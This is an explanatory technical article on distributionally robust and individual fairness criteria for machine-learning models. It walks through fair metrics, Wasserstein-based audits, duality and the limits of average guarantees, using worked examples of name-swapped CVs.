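# Distributionally robust fairness: bounding average individual-fairness violations over a Wasserstein neighbourhood of the data

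## Individual fairness, fair metrics and the distance between datasets

Distributionally robust fairness is a mathematical criterion for judging whether a machine-learning model treats comparable people alike. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun proposed it in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). An auditor takes a dataset of people and, within a set limit, replaces them with others who are comparable for the task. The model passes if its average error stays low whatever replacements the auditor makes. The criterion combines a rule about discrimination, that similar people should get similar treatment, with a branch of optimisation that deals with the worst case among many plausible populations.

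### A rule for every pair of people

The rule about similar treatment is called individual fairness, and its standard form comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They consider a classifier M that takes a person x and returns probabilities over outcomes, say a 70% chance of an interview and a 30% chance of rejection. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the purposes of the task, and let D be a distance between two sets of probabilities. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

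D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

When there are only two outcomes, one natural choice of D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of an interview. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may then have chances that differ by at most five percentage points, while two applicants at distance 1 may get any treatment at all. Later papers, that of Yurochkin and colleagues among them, let the model h produce any kind of output and add a constant L:

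d_Y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d_X(x, x′) for all x and x′.

Here d_X measures the distance between people and d_Y the distance between outputs. A function with this property is Lipschitz. The constant L limits how far outputs can differ for a given distance between people, so a smaller L makes the rule stricter.

Dwork and colleagues work with probabilities because a hard cut-off breaks the rule. The applicants just above and just below the line are nearly identical, yet only one gets an interview. A classifier that gives everybody the same chance always satisfies the rule but is useless to an employer, so Dwork and colleagues treat fairness as a constraint and let the decision-maker pursue its own aims within it.

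Much of the research on algorithmic fairness instead uses group measures, which compare averages across groups such as men and women. Statistical parity requires that each group receive good outcomes at the same rate. Other measures compare error rates, or check that a predicted 60% chance means the same thing in each group. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, reviews these definitions and their gaps. A model can satisfy them and still treat particular people unfairly. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a firm interviews the required number of minority candidates but picks unqualified ones, to build a case for discriminating later. The firm satisfies parity exactly, but group averages don't capture the unfairness to a strong minority candidate who lost her place. A model can also satisfy parity by sex and parity by race while being unfair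 to Black women. Binns nevertheless denies that group and individual fairness conflict in principle, and attributes the apparent conflict to unstated assumptions about what a measure is for in a given setting. The individual rule also has a gap, because it allows a model to treat most members of a minority very differently if d places them far from everybody else.

### The fair metric

What individual fairness requires therefore depends almost entirely on d. Suppose two CVs are identical except that one has the name Emily Walsh and the other Lakisha Washington. The job gives no reason to treat them differently, so the distance between them should be zero. A third CV, with the name Emily Walsh but three years' less experience, should be further from the first despite the shared name. A distance that is small when the task gives no reason for different treatment is called a fair metric. Yurochkin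 and colleagues call people who are close under this metric "comparable" rather than "similar", because they may differ in ways that matter a great deal socially, such as race.

One simple fair metric starts by writing each CV as a list of numbers. Take just two: years of experience, and a score for how strongly the name suggests one race or another. The squared distance is then

d(x₁, x₂)² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ Σ (x₁ − x₂),

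where the matrix Σ keeps the difference in experience and erases the difference in names. The erased directions form what is called the sensitive subspace, and moves along them are free. With six years of experience each, Emily and Lakisha are at distance 0. The Emily with three years is at distance 3 from both.

A metric that ignores only the sensitive attribute can still place comparable people far apart. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which gender affects education, and both affect income. A man in the example scores 1 on both education and income, but the same person's record as a woman would have education 0 and income −2. Deleting the gender column leaves these two records 4 units apart (1 for education plus 3 for income), although by construction the two people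 have the same underlying talents. Building a metric that treats them as comparable requires knowing the causal structure as well as the list of sensitive attributes.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it open to public discussion. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Later researchers have tried to learn metrics from data.

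### Changing the name on a CV

Economists were testing this sort of comparability long before computer scientists formalised it. In a correspondence study, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications and vary one feature at random. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They chose names from Massachusetts birth records that were much more common in one racial group than the other, and checked with people in Chicago that the names conveyed the intended race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker CVs, and they randomly chose one of each to carry an African-American-sounding name.

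CVs with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for CVs with African-American-sounding names. This 50% increase was about the same as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Stronger CVs did not close the gap. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, and the latter increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

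The names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the gap, but it is a gap in averages. Each employer received four different CVs, so the experiment does not show how one employer would have treated the same CV under both names. At 88% of the advertisements the two groups fared equally, mostly because nobody got a call. The researchers also counted callbacks, not job offers, and tested distinctive names rather than race itself. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also reports that the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so an average across employers is a poor guide to any one of them.

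An auditor testing a model instead of an employer can submit the same CV twice, which the economists could not do. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, describe the study using a map T that swaps the name on each CV, and the auditor counts how often the decision h(T(x)) differs from h(x). The share of changed decisions can be larger than the gap in callback rates but never smaller, because swaps that help applicants and swaps that hurt them cancel in the gap but both count as changed decisions.

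However, the map T is fixed in advance, so an audit based on it can detect discrimination by name but not by, say, postcode or membership of a particular club. A more demanding auditor would search all the changes that lead to comparable people for those that do the most damage. That search requires a measure of damage and a limit on how far the data may move.

### Loss, risk and the cost of moving data

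Loss is the penalty for one prediction. Suppose three applicants would all do well in a job, so each has the label 1, and a model estimates their chances of doing well at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the penalty is the squared error, the losses are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16. Risk is the average loss over a population, here 0.07. If changing the name on the first applicant's CV lowers the model's estimate from 0.9 to 0.6, the risk rises to 0.12, even though the original and edited applicants are equivalent for this job under the fair metric.

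The risk of a model h under a distribution P is E_P[ℓ(Z, h)], where ℓ is the loss and Z is a person together with a label. Nobody knows the true distribution of applicants, so P is usually the empirical distribution P_n, which gives each of the n people in the sample a weight of 1/n.

The limit on movement comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, trace the problem to Gaspard Monge in the eighteenth century. Moving a grain from one place to another has a cost, and the Wasserstein distance between two piles is based on the lowest total cost of turning the first into the second. In a dataset, people take the place of grains. Yurochkin and colleagues set the cost of moving one person to another at the squared fair distance, and make it infinite if the label changes,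 so that an auditor cannot turn a good worker into a bad one and then fault the prediction.

Take an invented dataset of three applicants with 2, 5 and 9 years of experience, all with white-sounding names, and a second dataset of three with 2, 6 and 7 years, all with African-American-sounding names. All six have the same label. Names are free to change, so the cost of each move is the squared difference in years:

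| | To 2 years | To 6 years | To 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 years | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| From 5 years | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| From 9 years | 49 | 9 | 4 |

Of the six ways to pair the two sets of people, the best sends 2 to 2, 5 to 6 and 9 to 7, for a total of 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, or 5/3 ≈ 1.67 per person. The next best sends 5 to 7 and 9 to 6, for a total of 13. Splitting a person's weight between several destinations can't lower the total, because Peyré and Cuturi show that with equal numbers of equally weighted points, some one-to-one pairing is always optimal. The distance between the datasets is therefore about 1.67. If one person in the second dataset had a different label, every pairing would match someone with a person who has a different label, and the distance would be infinite.

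The general definition is

W(P, Q) = the minimum of E[c(z, z′)] over all plans for moving P onto Q,

where c is the transport cost. Textbooks usually take a square root at the end when the cost is a squared distance, which would give 1.29 here. Yurochkin and colleagues do not, so their budget is in units of squared fair distance. There is another departure from the textbook. An ordinary metric gives zero only when two things are identical, but two datasets that differ only in the names have a fair Wasserstein distance of zero. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that many theorems about this kind of optimisation assume the ordinary property, and they prove a replacement for the central one that covers their causal metrics.

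Dwork and colleagues had already used a close relative of this distance to connect their rule with group fairness. Their version averages the fair distance itself rather than its square. They showed that the smallest average fair distance over all ways of moving one group onto another limits how much the two groups' acceptance rates can differ under an individually fair classifier, so groups that are close under the metric automatically get nearly equal rates. In the example, the best plan moves people by 0, 1 and 2 years, an average of 1. If the metric counts each year as 0.1, no classifier that obeys their original rule can accept the two groups at rates more than ten percentage points apart.

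### Planning for the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to optimise the average result under the worst distribution in a set of candidates. Accounts of it usually begin with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming optimises the average result under one distribution and can go badly wrong if that distribution is mistaken. Robust optimisation optimises for the worst outcome in a set, however improbable, and can be far too cautious.

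When the candidates are all the distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data, the problem is to choose the model h that minimises

max { E_P[ℓ(Z, h)] : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε }.

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst-case risk. In the example above, a tolerance ε of 2 puts the second dataset inside the neighbourhood of the first, and a tolerance of 1 leaves it out. The method was developed because a model chosen for doing best on a sample tends to do worse on new data, a problem unrelated to discrimination. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) interpret ε as the largest error in estimating the true distribution against which one wants protection. Yurochkin and colleagues kept the formula but changed the distance, making it small between comparable people and large between others. The nearby datasets are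 then mostly populations that a fair model should handle equally well, and ε limits how far the auditor can move people.

### Pairs that no sample contains

Average risk replaces the original rule, which protects every pair of people, because nobody can verify that rule from data. A model could satisfy the inequality on all of the almost 12 million pairs in a sample the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's and still violate it for someone who might apply next year. Dwork and colleagues mostly assumed that the whole set of people was available, and remarked that having only a subsample adds the problem of extending the classifier to everybody else.

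A sample can easily miss a violation. Suppose a model treats applicants fairly except in one small region of possible CVs that contains one applicant in 10,000. A random sample of 4,870 people misses that region entirely with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^4,870, or about 61%. A larger sample would probably find it, but the rule covers regions of any size, and for any fixed sample size some region would be small enough to miss. Yurochkin and Sun note that violations in a region of probability zero are generally impossible to detect. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, say that a method that learns from samples cannot guarantee fairness for all pairs, whatever its computing power. An auditor who can query the model directly can invent applicants instead of relying on real ones, but still has to know where to look, because there are far too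 many possible CVs to try them all.

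## The criterion and how it is computed

An auditor who can test a model on invented applicants must choose which ones to try. Yurochkin and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem in which the auditor searches for the population of comparable people on which the model performs worst. The solution gives the worst-case risk and shows which changes to which people produce it.

### The auditor's problem

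The auditor has a model h and a sample of n people, each with features xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The auditor keeps the model fixed and looks for the highest risk over all distributions within ε of the sample. The transport cost of moving from x to x′ is again the squared fair distance, (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′), and changing a label has infinite cost. The auditor can therefore alter an applicant's name, postcode or hobbies, but not the label.

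Yurochkin and colleagues first write the metric with a stray square root, which sets the squared distance equal to what should be the distance. Their proofs and appendix use the form above.

Yurochkin and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-distributionally robustly fair if

max { E_P[ℓ(Z, h)] : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε } ≤ δ.

The violation bound δ is the largest worst-case risk that still counts as fair. The tolerance ε limits the average change across everyone in the data, so the auditor can leave most people's data unchanged and concentrate the changes on a few.

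Another way to define a nearby population is to keep the same people and change how much each of them counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, allows only this kind of change, because any population that includes someone outside the sample is infinitely far away. An auditor who used it could give more weight to applicants called Lakisha who were already in the data, but could not change the name on Emily's CV to Lakisha.

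Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, add that Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores how close two values are. They compare the distribution of greys in a low-contrast copy of a photograph with those in the original and in a version too dark to make out. The original is further from the copy than the dark version is under Kullback–Leibler divergence (5.05 against 2.33), but closer under the Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0), which is the sensible order. The fair metric can influence the audit only if the distance between populations depends on the distance between people, as the Wasserstein distance does.

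### Four applicants

Take an invented sample of four applicants, each with a weight of 1/4, and suppose that each has only one comparable counterpart worth considering. Replacing an applicant with the counterpart adds some loss and uses some of the budget:

| Applicant | Extra loss | Transport cost | Extra loss per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
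| Third | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0 | any | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.005, the auditor does best by first moving the applicant whose move adds the most loss per unit of tolerance used. Moving the first applicant uses 0.01/4 = 0.0025 of the tolerance and raises the average loss by 0.6/4 = 0.15. Moving the second would use 0.02/4 = 0.005, but only 0.0025 is left, so the auditor moves half of the second applicant's weight, which adds 0.3/8 = 0.0375. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.15 + 0.0375 = 0.1875 above the ordinary risk.

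Moving half an applicant makes sense if each record stands for a large group of similar people, half of whom change. If the auditor had to move whole records, the best option within the budget would be to move only the first applicant, for a rise of 0.15. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one person's weight, between two destinations. The split matters with four people, but with several thousand it hardly changes the average, provided that losses are bounded. Yurochkin and colleagues overlook the split when they describe the worst case as sending each person to exactly one place.

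The order of moves is even simpler when the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Overturning any correct decision then adds the same amount to the loss, so the auditor starts with the people closest to the cut-off under the fair metric and works outwards until the budget runs out. Gao and Kleywegt describe this greedy procedure for the general problem of moving as much weight as possible out of a region.

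### From a budget to a price

Real applicants have countless possible counterparts, and the auditor has to choose destinations for everybody at once because they all draw on the same budget. The standard method replaces the budget with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost and lets the auditor move people as far as she likes. The problem with the penalty is called the dual, and its derivation takes four steps.

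The auditor describes each candidate population by a plan Π for reaching it from the data. Let Z be a person drawn from the sample and Z′ the person who takes their place. The auditor maximises E_Π[ℓ(Z′, h)] while keeping E_Π[c(Z, Z′)] at or below ε. Both averages are linear in the plan. If only K kinds of people can exist, a plan is a K-by-K table of how much weight moves from each kind to each other kind. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, point out that the auditor's problem is then a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

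The second step introduces the price. Any plan within the budget has ε − E_Π[c(Z, Z′)] ≥ 0, so adding λ times this quantity cannot lower the total:

E_Π[ℓ(Z′, h)] ≤ λε + E_Π[ℓ(Z′, h) − λc(Z, Z′)].

In the third step the auditor drops the budget and considers every possible plan on the right-hand side. That can only make its largest value bigger. It also separates the problem into n smaller ones, because one person's destination no longer affects what the auditor can afford for anybody else. For each person the auditor needs only

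ℓ_λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = max over x of { ℓ((x, yᵢ), h) − λd(xᵢ, x)² },

the highest loss available after paying for the move. It follows that for every λ ≥ 0,

worst-case risk ≤ λε + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_λ(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The last step is to choose the λ that makes this upper bound as small as possible. The duality theorem states that the smallest bound is exact:

max { E_P[ℓ(Z, h)] : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε } = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) }.

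For the four applicants it is easier to subtract the ordinary risk from both sides and work with the extra loss. At λ = 15, the charge for the budget is 15 × 0.005 = 0.075. The first applicant offers a net gain of 0.6 − 15 × 0.01 = 0.45. The second offers 0.3 − 15 × 0.02 = 0, and the third and fourth are better left where they are. The average net gain is 0.45/4 = 0.1125, and the total is 0.075 + 0.1125 = 0.1875, the same as before. Every other price gives a higher total:

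| Price λ | λε | Average net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.1875 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The best λ, called the dual price, is the increase in worst-case risk per unit of extra tolerance. Here the auditor would use a small increase in tolerance on the second applicant, which adds 15 units of loss per unit of transport cost, so raising the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.006 would raise the worst-case risk by 0.015.

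### Why the bound is exact

Yurochkin and colleagues took the duality theorem from Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a shorter proof, based on how the worst-case risk V(ε) changes with the budget ε.

V is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the budget grows. To see why, suppose the auditor applies the best plan for a budget of 0.002 to half of everybody's weight and the best plan for a budget of 0.008 to the other half. This mixture stays within a budget of 0.005 and gives a risk halfway between those of the two plans, so the best plan for 0.005 must give at least that much risk. In the example, the extra losses at 0.002 and 0.008 are 0.12 and 0.2275, which average about 0.174, less than the extra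 loss of 0.1875 at 0.005.

Because V is concave, its graph never rises above the line that touches it at ε. If that line has slope λ, then V(ρ) ≤ V(ε) + λ(ρ − ε) for every budget ρ, so V(ρ) − λρ is largest at ρ = ε. This largest value is also the best net result for an auditor with an unlimited budget when λ is deducted for each unit used, which is the average of ℓ_λ. So V(ε) − λε equals this average, and adding λε to both sides gives the theorem. For the four applicants, V(ε) = 0.1875 and λ = 15, and V(ε) − λε = 0.1125, which is the average net gain in the table.

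This proof suits fair metrics because it assumes very little about the cost function. The cost of staying put must be zero, but the cost of moving to a different person may also be zero, and some moves may have infinite cost. The proof therefore covers cost functions that assign zero cost to changing a name and infinite cost to changing a label, subject to a technical condition that allows the auditor to choose each person's destination separately. Gao and Kleywegt's proof assumes an ordinary metric, as do the theorems that Ehyaei and colleagues had to replace.

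The dual requires a tolerance greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which all the data sit at one point, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. If the tolerance is zero, the auditor cannot move the data, so the risk stays at 0. With any positive tolerance, she can move all the data slightly and raise the risk to 1. The dual gives 1 in both cases, so it is wrong when the tolerance is zero.

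The worst-case risk can also be infinite. Gao and Kleywegt show that this happens under an ordinary metric if the loss grows faster than the transport cost as distance increases. A fair metric makes the problem more likely because moves in a sensitive direction have zero transport cost at any distance. Suppose a model gives even a tiny weight to an unbounded score for how strongly a name suggests a race. The auditor could push that score towards infinity without adding to the transport cost, and with a common loss such as the logarithmic loss, the risk would go to infinity too. Yurochkin and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the loss is bounded. In practice, an auditor also has to decide which feature values a real person could have.

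### The unfair map

Solving the dual also shows where the model goes wrong. For a given price, the destination that maximises each person's net loss is

T_λ(xᵢ) = the x that maximises ℓ((x, yᵢ), h) − λd(xᵢ, x)².

Yurochkin and colleagues call T_λ the unfair map. At λ = 15 it moves the first of the four applicants to the counterpart and leaves the third and fourth where they are. For the second applicant, moving and staying give the same net loss, so the auditor can split that applicant's weight between the two.

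Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate the map with a drawing of a large group of points on the left and a small group on the right. Horizontal position stands for group membership, so the fair metric ignores it. A logistic regression trained on all the points draws a slanted boundary that fits the large group and misclassifies many members of the small one. The unfair map then moves points almost horizontally to where the model's loss is much higher. The moved points don't have to resemble anyone in the data, so the map can reveal unequal treatment that a comparison of existing records would miss. The pairs of original and altered records also give an auditor evidence about particular kinds of applicants, which a single risk figure would not.

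Yurochkin and colleagues use a simple feedback rule to find the right λ. The auditor guesses a λ, draws a batch of people, finds each one's worst destination at that λ, and compares the average transport cost with ε. She raises λ if the average is above ε and lowers it if the average is below. At λ = 10, the first two applicants in the example both move, at an average cost of 0.0075, so λ has to rise. At λ = 20, only the first moves, at a cost of 0.0025, so λ has to fall. The rule therefore pushes λ towards 15 from either side. A version that also updates the model can train it to have a low worst-case risk.

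Finding each person's worst destination remains difficult. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) describes the main value of duality as reducing an infinite-dimensional problem to a search for a single number, provided that the average of these inner maxima can be computed. For a neural network, the search for the worst destination usually stops before it reaches the true maximum, as Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, so it can understate the worst-case risk.

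### Fairness mixed with accuracy

The definition limits the loss itself, so a model can fail for being inaccurate even if it treats everybody identically. Suppose that Emily and Lakisha have identical CVs apart from their names and would both do well in the job, so both have the label 1. The loss is the squared error, and the auditor can change nothing but the names, which is free. Four possible models give these results:

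| Estimate for Emily | Estimate for Lakisha | Ordinary risk | Worst-case risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

With a violation bound of 0.2, the model that favours Emily by 30 percentage points passes, while the model that gives both women 0.5 fails, even though changing the name never affects its output. The criterion therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order if it is used to test only equal treatment.

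Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is connected with accuracy. They note that the original rule of Dwork and colleagues compares a model's outputs for two people, whereas theirs compares the output for an altered version of a person with the original person's label. They don't treat this difference as a fault. Their choice has some merit, because a developer could satisfy a rule that required only equal treatment by making everyone's predictions equally bad.

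The connection causes more trouble when the labels are unfair. Suppose a past manager gave Emily the label 1 and Lakisha the label 0 despite their identical CVs. A model that reproduces these labels has an ordinary risk of 0, but an auditor who swaps the names raises the risk to 1, so the criterion catches the discrimination. A model that gives both women 0.5 has a worst-case risk of 0.25. No model can do better, because the auditor can choose either name for each label at no transport cost, and 0.5 is the best single estimate for one person labelled 1 and another labelled 0. Requiring a worst-case risk below 0.25 therefore rules out every model, including those that treat the two women identically. Yurochkin and colleagues do not work through such a case, but they say that if every fair model in the available class performs poorly, trying to learn a fair one is futile.

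### The fairness gap

One remedy is to subtract the ordinary risk and limit only the rise in loss that the auditor can cause:

max { E_P[ℓ(Z, h)] : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε } − E_{P_n}[ℓ(Z, h)] ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the fairness gap, shown in the last column of the table above. It is never negative, because the auditor can always leave the data unchanged. For the four applicants it is 0.1875, whatever their ordinary losses are. A constant model has a gap of zero if its loss depends only on its estimate and the label, as squared error does.

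Yurochkin and colleagues use the gap in the theoretical part of their paper, describing an individually fair model as one with a small gap. Xue and colleagues estimate it in an audit. Maity and colleagues define distributionally robust fairness by the gap. They credit this definition to the 2020 conference version of Yurochkin and colleagues' paper, but the formal definition there limits the worst-case risk itself. The same name and the same pair (ε, δ) can therefore refer to two different requirements.

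Since losses are not negative, a model that meets the original requirement also meets the one based on the gap, for the same ε and δ. The reverse holds only if the ordinary risk is also low. For example, a model with an ordinary risk of 0.05 and a gap of 0.1 has a worst-case risk of 0.15.

Dropping the limit on loss lets a developer close the gap by treating the favoured group worse. In the first model in the table, lowering Emily's estimate from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the gap from 0.075 to zero without raising Lakisha's. The worst-case risk stays at 0.16, so the change would not help the model pass the original test. To lower that risk, the developer has to raise Lakisha's estimate.

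The gap also misses unequal treatment when the data contain only people the model treats badly. Suppose the sample consists entirely of good applicants called Lakisha, to whom the first model gives 0.6. Renaming them Emily would raise the estimate to 0.9 and lower the loss from 0.16 to 0.01. The auditor only makes changes that raise the loss, so the gap is zero. The same model has a gap of 0.15 on a sample of equally good applicants called Emily. An auditor who relies on the gap therefore needs data from both the groups the model favours and those it harms.

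### Bounding the change in output

Yurochkin and Sun leave the labels out altogether. Their variant, distributional individual fairness, limits the average change in the model's output when the auditor replaces each person X with a comparable person X′. They define

R(h) = max { E[d_Y(h(X), h(X′))] : E[d_X(X, X′)] ≤ ε },

where X follows the distribution of people in the data, the auditor chooses X′, and d_Y is the distance between outputs from the original rule for pairs. A model satisfies the requirement if R(h) ≤ δ.

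In the sample of applicants called Lakisha, renaming them all changes the estimate by 0.3, so R(h) is at least 0.3 even though the fairness gap is zero. A change counts towards R(h) whether it helps or harms the applicant and whether it improves or worsens the prediction. This is closer to what Dwork and colleagues intended, which was that comparable people should get similar outputs even if one output is more accurate.

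The derivation of the dual barely changes. The auditor replaces the loss after a move with the change in output, and obtains

R(h) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[max over x′ of (d_Y(h(X), h(x′)) − λd_X(X, x′))] }.

Computing the exact value is again infeasible for neural networks, so *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds. The tolerance ε is also in different units, because this definition uses the fair distance rather than its square. A counterpart whose squared distance is 0.01 therefore counts as 0.1, and the same numerical ε allows different moves under the two criteria. In their experiments, however, Yurochkin and Sun use squared differences both between people and between outputs.

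They say their requirement is stronger than the risk-based one and implies it. This is true of the fairness gap if the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the output and both criteria use the same transport cost. The gap then cannot exceed K × R(h). For a squared error on probabilities, K is 2, so an average change in output of at most 0.1 keeps the gap at or below 0.2.

The logarithmic loss, which is common in training, has no such K when the outputs are probabilities. If the true label is 1 and the predicted probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the output changes by only 0.009 but the loss rises by about 2.3. Such a K does exist if the outputs are instead the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, which Yurochkin and Sun use in their experiments.

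No version of the argument recovers the original limit on worst-case risk, because R(h) does not measure whether the predictions are right. Yurochkin and Sun give the example of a model that outputs 0 for everybody, which satisfies their requirement perfectly. They therefore train a model by minimising the ordinary risk plus ρ × R(h), where the developer chooses the weight ρ according to how much accuracy she will trade for equal treatment.

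## What an average guarantee promises an individual

A job applicant who hears that a model has passed a test based on an average learns less about her own case than about applicants in general. Suppose changing the names on CVs changes the model's output by 0.02 on average. The name change could shift every applicant's chance of an interview by two percentage points, or it could move one applicant in 50 from a certain interview to a certain rejection and not affect the other 49.

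### From an average to a share of people

Yurochkin and Sun show that a bound on the average limits how many people can face a large change. Their result concerns distributional individual fairness, which caps the average change in output at δ when the average move is at most ε. Let m(x) be the largest change in output that the auditor can cause by replacing person x with a counterpart within fair distance ε. If the model satisfies the requirement, then for every τ > 0

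P(m(X) ≥ τ) ≤ δ/τ.

To prove it, suppose the auditor replaces every person with the counterpart within ε that changes the output most. Each move is at most ε long, so the average move is too, and the plan stays within the budget. The average change it causes, E[m(X)], is therefore at most δ. People whose output changes by τ or more contribute at least τ times their share of the population to that average, and everyone else contributes at least zero. This gives Markov's inequality, τ × P(m(X) ≥ τ) ≤ E[m(X)]. Since E[m(X)] ≤ δ, dividing by τ gives the result.

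With δ = 0.02, at most 20% of people can have a counterpart within ε whose output differs by 0.1 or more, and at most 4% can have one whose output differs by 0.5 or more. For differences of 0.02 or less, the bound is at least 100%, so it is uninformative. A better proof could not tighten the bound, because the true share can equal it. This happens if exactly 4% of people have a counterpart at distance ε whose output differs by 0.5 and no move changes anyone else's output, which makes the average 0.02.

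### What the shared budget adds

The same proof works for the fairness gap, with extra loss in place of the change in output and moves measured by squared distance. In the sample of four applicants, the smallest move that adds any loss has a squared distance of 0.01. A pointwise test that limited each applicant's squared distance to 0.005 would therefore find no extra loss. The pooled test limits only the average to 0.005, so some applicants can move farther when others stay where they are, and it finds a gap of 0.1875.

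Pooling also extends the guarantee to more distant counterparts. Yurochkin and Sun's argument only covers counterparts within ε, but a slightly longer one, which they do not give, covers a larger radius r. Let p be the share of people who have a counterpart within r that changes the output (or adds loss) by at least τ. Moving all of them to such counterparts shifts the population by an average distance of at most pr.

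- If pr ≤ ε, the auditor can afford to move them all. The average gain is at least pτ, so p ≤ δ/τ as before.
- If pr > ε, she can move a fraction ε/(pr) of each person's weight. The average gain is at least τε/r, so δ/τ ≥ ε/r.

The second case is impossible when δ/τ is below ε/r, and the original bound then holds at the larger radius too.

The first of the four applicants, whose counterpart adds 0.6 to the loss at a transport cost of 0.01, provides a check. Here δ/τ = 0.1875/0.6 ≈ 31% and ε/r = 0.005/0.01 = 50%, so the condition holds. At most 31% of applicants can therefore have a counterpart that adds at least 0.6 to the loss at a transport cost of 0.01 or less. The true share is 25%.

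Ignoring the condition can be badly misleading. Suppose instead that all four applicants had a counterpart that added 0.3 at a transport cost of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.005, the auditor could move only a quarter of the total weight, and the gap would be 0.075. Dividing by 0.3 gives 25%, although all four applicants are affected. Here ε/r is also 25%, so the condition fails. Changes with zero transport cost, such as a new name, lie within every radius, and the original guarantee covers them whatever the tolerance.

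### One scale or all of them

The original rule for pairs applies at every distance. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves that this rule is equivalent to a requirement on each person separately. For every radius ρ, replacing that person with anyone within distance ρ must not change the output by more than Lρ. Distributional individual fairness instead sets one tolerance and one limit on the average.

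A model that gives 0.6 to every CV with a white-sounding name and 0.5 to every other CV breaks the original rule for every L, because the rule requires identical outputs for people at distance zero. It still passes the average test with δ = 0.1 at any tolerance, because no replacement changes its output by more than 0.1.

Yurochkin and Sun call the average test more stringent in some ways because of the pooled budget. This is true compared with a pointwise test at a single radius, but not compared with the full rule. If a model obeys the rule with constant L, its average change in output is at most L times the average distance moved, so it passes the average test with δ = Lε at every tolerance.

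The converse nearly holds. Suppose a model passes with δ = Lε at every tolerance, but some group with positive probability has counterparts that break the rule. The auditor could move only that group and cause an average change of more than L times the average cost, so the model would fail at some tolerance. (Neither argument is in Yurochkin and Sun's paper.) In principle, the individual therefore loses more from testing at a single tolerance than from averaging. A small group would still be hard to find this way, because a group of one applicant in 10,000 would shift the average by only a ten-thousandth of the change that each member faces.

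### Averaging over tasks

An average can also be taken over many decisions about the same person. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) starts from a weakness of group averages. A classifier can have equal false positive rates by sex and by race even if it jails all the men of one race, all the women of the other, and nobody else.

Their alternative suits people who face many decisions, such as pupils who apply to several schools. A person's error rate E(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about x, averaged over tasks. A system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if there is some common rate γ such that

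P(|E(X) − γ| > α) ≤ β.

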